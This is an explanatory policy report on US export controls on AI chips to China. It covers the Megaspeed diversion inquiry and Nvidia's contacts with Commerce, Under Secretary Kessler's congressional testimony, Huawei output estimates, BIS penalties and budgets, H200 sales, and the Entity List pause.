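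### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia technology from June 2024 to February 2026, judging by trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). BIS agents suspected that some of the chips had reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), dated 16 November and issued the next day, gives the official chronology of the Megaspeed inquiry. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025, the same month the three guidance documents came out, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected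 the company's site with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a fuller account from The New York Times, based largely on unnamed sources. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the BIS agents by email that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler instructed them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. The joint statement does not mention the emails or Kessler. The departments said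 they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in public reporting, but did not identify it. No published investigation has found wrongdoing by Kessler, and on 1 December Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) still classed the allegations as resting on news reports alone.

YAC News adds that someone at Commerce told the investigators in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, some weeks after Teter had called him. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction. The outlet cautions that the timing does not prove the call led to the instruction or that the instruction affected the case. The instruction could equally have shielded the investigators from further approaches or restricted them. Nvidia said that Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules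 and help stop illegal shipments.

On 4 November 2026, Moolenaar and the Republican chairs of the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to attend a closed briefing two weeks later, according to Public Trust Tracker. After Huang resigned later that month, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats want to know whether the company's contacts with Commerce influenced the chip diversion inquiry. Senator Maria Cantwell separately challenged how Commerce had handled restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes'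 *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, for publication in the Federal Register two days later. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes from it. The licence requirement applies to everything covered by the EAR, not only chips. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

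BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. It had told companies in May 2025 that it could list them without a violation, so it did not need to wait for a criminal case to succeed. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the site visit in June 2025, so BIS also had no need to delay the listing to avoid alerting it. BIS listed it 17 months after that visit. If the trade records are right, Megaspeed was still obtaining equipment with Nvidia technology eight months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, presumably through other suppliers. An earlier listing would have required those suppliers to apply for licences that BIS would probably have refused.

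## Kessler's testimony to Congress on China

Kessler made his first promises to Congress about export enforcement at his confirmation hearing before the Senate Banking Committee on 27 February 2025. Senators asked him about reports that TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of chips that went to Huawei. He called this "a huge concern" and said that BIS should use its full enforcement and penalty powers (Freifeld, *Report of TSMC chips that went to Huawei 'huge concern'*, 2025).

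Kessler was more guarded in March, while the Senate was still considering his nomination. Senators asked whether Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, had broken US law by using American technology to make 7-nanometre chips. Kessler would not say yes or no, but he promised to review the case. A nominee has some reason not to prejudge a case he may soon oversee, but Peters, a later nominee to BIS, answered "Yes" to the same question, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Advanced by Senate Panel Commits to Vigorous Enforcement* (2025).

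The day before the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, urged Kessler to strengthen the Biden administration's AI chip rules, citing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China* (2025). In his opening statement, *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* (2025), Kessler promised strong enforcement, but also a "balanced approach" that would not burden American companies with overly complex rules. Eleven weeks later, the Commerce Department gave the burden on companies as one of its two reasons for abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule.

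### How many chips Huawei could make

On 12 June 2025 Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia. He estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, fewer than it needed, and that "most or all" would go to companies in China. But he warned against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly, according to Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025).

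Supporters of tighter controls could cite Kessler's figure for Huawei to argue that if the company could not meet demand at home, the controls on chipmaking equipment were probably working, and any American chips sold to China would relieve a shortage. Opponents could cite his warning that China was catching up to argue that the controls were costing American companies a huge market while giving Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Axios reported that some people in the industry were making this argument at the time.

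The estimate that nearly all of Huawei's chips would stay in China in 2025 got less attention, but it weakened one argument for selling American chips freely in other countries. If it was right, Huawei could hardly replace Nvidia in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that year.

Estimates for 2026 use a different unit. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate Banking Committee figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). They put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a powerful Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation, against about 6.89 million for the United States. That looks lower than Kessler's figure, but one B300 does the work of several Ascends. Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. Taking the B300 as a leading chip gives a rough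 range:

62,000 × 5 = 310,000 Huawei chips

160,000 × 8 = 1,280,000 Huawei chips

Even the low end of the range is above Kessler's maximum for 2025, so he was right to warn against complacency. But the case for the controls still holds, because Huawei would produce only about 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States.

China also had sources of chips other than Huawei. Feith cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. A low figure for Huawei's factories was therefore a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies had.

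### Penalties, staff and money

Kessler's two hearings in the House were formally about his agency's budget. In June 2025 he defended a request for $303 million, which he called the largest investment in BIS's history. The money would have paid for nearly 200 more enforcement agents in the United States and raised the number of export control officers overseas from 12 to 30. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, supported the increase but objected that the same budget would cut the National Science Foundation's chip research funding by 54%, Axios reported.

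Kessler testified again on 14 July 2026, this time before the full House Foreign Affairs Committee, and made a larger request. The enforcement figures come from his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

He also asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions, including engineers to support enforcement cases, for the part of BIS that handles licences. Legis1, a political news service, reported that the full request would add $215 million and bring BIS's budget to $450 million. That implies a 2026 budget of about $235 million, well below the $303 million he had sought a year earlier.

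Kessler told the committee that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. He wrote that they rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's amount. He listed three large cases from the past year: $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software, and $36 million from Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software.

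These penalties are substantial, but none of the three cases involved AI chips. On AI chips, Kessler cited an indictment of three people accused of diverting servers through Southeast Asia. This is apparently the case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others, which Feith put at $2.5 billion. The penalties show that BIS was punishing some companies much more heavily, but not that fewer chips were reaching China. Large investigations can also take years, so some of the increase may come from work that began under Biden.

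Kessler's argument for more staff is stronger. He said that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though his request would only slightly more than double the number of positions. Inspecting foreign data centres and tracing who owns their customers takes people, and even 65 officials overseas would be few for that work.

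### Selling the H200 to China

At the July hearing, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 had begun shipping to China. Legis1 reported that BIS had approved about $10 billion in licences, but Kessler said very few chips had shipped under them.

The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, with more memory. If each chip cost $30,000, the licences would cover roughly this many:

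$10,000,000,000 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 333,000 H200s

That is more than six times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a second-tier country buy under ordinary licences over three years.

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The rule that followed in January requires a US laboratory to test the chips and limits exports to half the volume sold to American customers. Trump also signed a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States for re-export, which gave the government a way to collect its share, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*.

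Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, argued for the policy before the House Science Committee in January. He said that China still could not buy Nvidia's best chips, and that Chinese companies could use the H200 only in China, not in data centres abroad that would compete with American cloud companies. When a Democrat raised military uses, Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do that work. Rich McCormick, a Republican member, welcomed the sales as a way to keep American technology the standard.

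The critics came from both parties. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, The Star reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of using export controls as leverage in tariff talks. After Kessler's testimony, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026) that China would use the chips to relieve a shortage while building up its own industry, and would not come to depend on American chips.

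Kratsios's reply about military use is the weakest part of the administration's case. China may have had chips that could handle military work, but more and better chips would let it do more. Burnham notes that the H200 is six times as powerful as the other American chips Nvidia could sell there. The limits on volume are a better answer, although a limit of half of American sales could still allow a very large number of chips.

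Kessler told the committee that BIS had screened buyers for national security risks, refused some orders, and required buyers to accept inspections. Burnham wrote that Kessler did not rule out approving more sales. These safeguards may matter, but they probably do not explain why so few chips had shipped. In January, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report cited by The Star. Feith said China had received no H200s by April, and thought Chinese resistance might explain this as much as American discipline did.

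Trump decided to open the market, but Kessler's agency, BIS, wrote the conditions into the regulations and decides on licences together with other departments. Kessler therefore shares responsibility for who receives the chips and for how carefully BIS checks them. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review AI chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

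### Blackwell chips and foreign factories

Legis1 reported that Bill Huizenga, a Republican, pressed Kessler on the guidance of 31 May 2026, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. BIS had limited its concession to bona fide operators, so knowing smugglers could not rely on it. But a Chinese subsidiary that had bought chips in good faith could continue using them, even though the administration's policy was to keep Blackwells from all Chinese buyers. Ordering those companies to stop, however, would have punished them for a misunderstanding that BIS had helped to cause.

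Rep. Young Kim (2026), a Republican who chairs the East Asia subcommittee, asked about another possible loophole that would let Chinese companies get American-designed chips from overseas factories. She also asked how far Japan and the Netherlands had come in aligning their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. That alignment matters a good deal for Huawei's future output. Feith had told the Senate a month earlier that Chinese companies were still buying enormous amounts of equipment from both countries.

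Nine days after the hearing, Warren wrote to Kessler about the gap in chip manufacturers' checks on their customers; Moolenaar would raise the same gap in August. She criticised Kessler for not confirming that BIS was still enforcing the worldwide licence requirement those checks relied on. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she invoked a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that entitles the senior member of either party on the responsible committee to information from BIS.

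### The Entity List and companies' affiliates

Members also complained that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Govly's summary of the July hearing. The pause began around the time Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea.

Under the truce, BIS also suspended its affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The rule, published on 30 September 2025, automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by a listed one. The list normally covers only the companies named on it, so a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed.

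If a listed Chinese chipmaker owns 60% of an unlisted trading company in Singapore, the affiliates rule would require an American supplier to get a licence before selling the trading company a machine part covered by the EAR. While the rule is suspended, the supplier may not need one. The suspension matters more for the equipment and parts that Chinese companies need to make their own chips than it does for advanced AI chips, because any buyer with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for those.

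The administration's case for both measures rests on the value of the truce. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It agreed in Busan to suspend its newest controls on these metals. A short pause in new U.S. restrictions could be a reasonable concession in return. Lutnick later made a similar argument about chip diversion, warning Trump that new controls would start a trade war.

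Feith replied that the administration had shelved the affiliates rule because Beijing threatened to retaliate, which reopened an easy way around the Entity List. He said new listings in 2026 were on track to be the fewest in a decade, although evidence of smuggling was growing. He acknowledged that BIS had reportedly restricted sales to one Chinese chip factory through "is informed" letters, but thought such letters were no substitute for public listings. A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so other suppliers may not know there is a problem.

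Protecting the trade truce is also a weak excuse for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Bessent said the US Trade Representative, whose office negotiates trade agreements, had supported the listing too, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). The companies that BIS listed with Megaspeed in November 2026 were also all in Southeast Asia rather than China.

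BIS had meanwhile extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. Kessler signed the notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), in which BIS gives no policy reason. His signature makes him formally responsible for the extension, but the original suspension carried out an agreement Trump had made. No public document shows who decided to pause additions to the Entity List, and other departments also vote on those additions.

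### What he has said about AI itself

In his prepared statements, Kessler presents AI mainly as a field in which the United States must stay ahead of China. In February 2025 he listed it first, before quantum computing and hypersonic weapons, among technologies where China was catching up. In his July 2026 testimony the term "AI" appears only in the hearing's title, "the AI Arms Race and the ICTS Office", although he discusses the diversion of advanced chips.

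Neither statement discusses dangers that AI could pose regardless of who controls it, such as helping with weapons and cyberattacks. BIS had cited both risks in January 2025 as a reason to slow the spread of the most advanced models. Both statements are short, and the second is a funding request, so they are poor evidence of what Kessler thinks about such dangers.

### New demands for testimony

The Nvidia scandal led Congress to make further requests of Kessler. On 12 November 2026, Mast asked him to appear at a House Foreign Affairs hearing on 3 December, Mollenkamp reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026).

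Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, wanted to question Lutnick first. When Lutnick withdrew from a hearing planned for 10 December, Scott announced that he was "summoning" Kessler, though his letter asked Kessler to appear voluntarily that day, according to IANS's *US Commerce Secretary agrees to Dec 17 Senate Banking appearance* (2026). Scott also threatened Lutnick with a subpoena. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) then confirmed that Lutnick would testify in public on 17 December.

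Scott also ordered the department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. The order covers discussions about the Entity List, any instructions to pause, limit or transfer enforcement cases, and officials' encrypted messages with the companies' lawyers and lobbyists, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Those records could show whether Kessler held back the listing of Megaspeed on his own initiative or on Lutnick's instructions.
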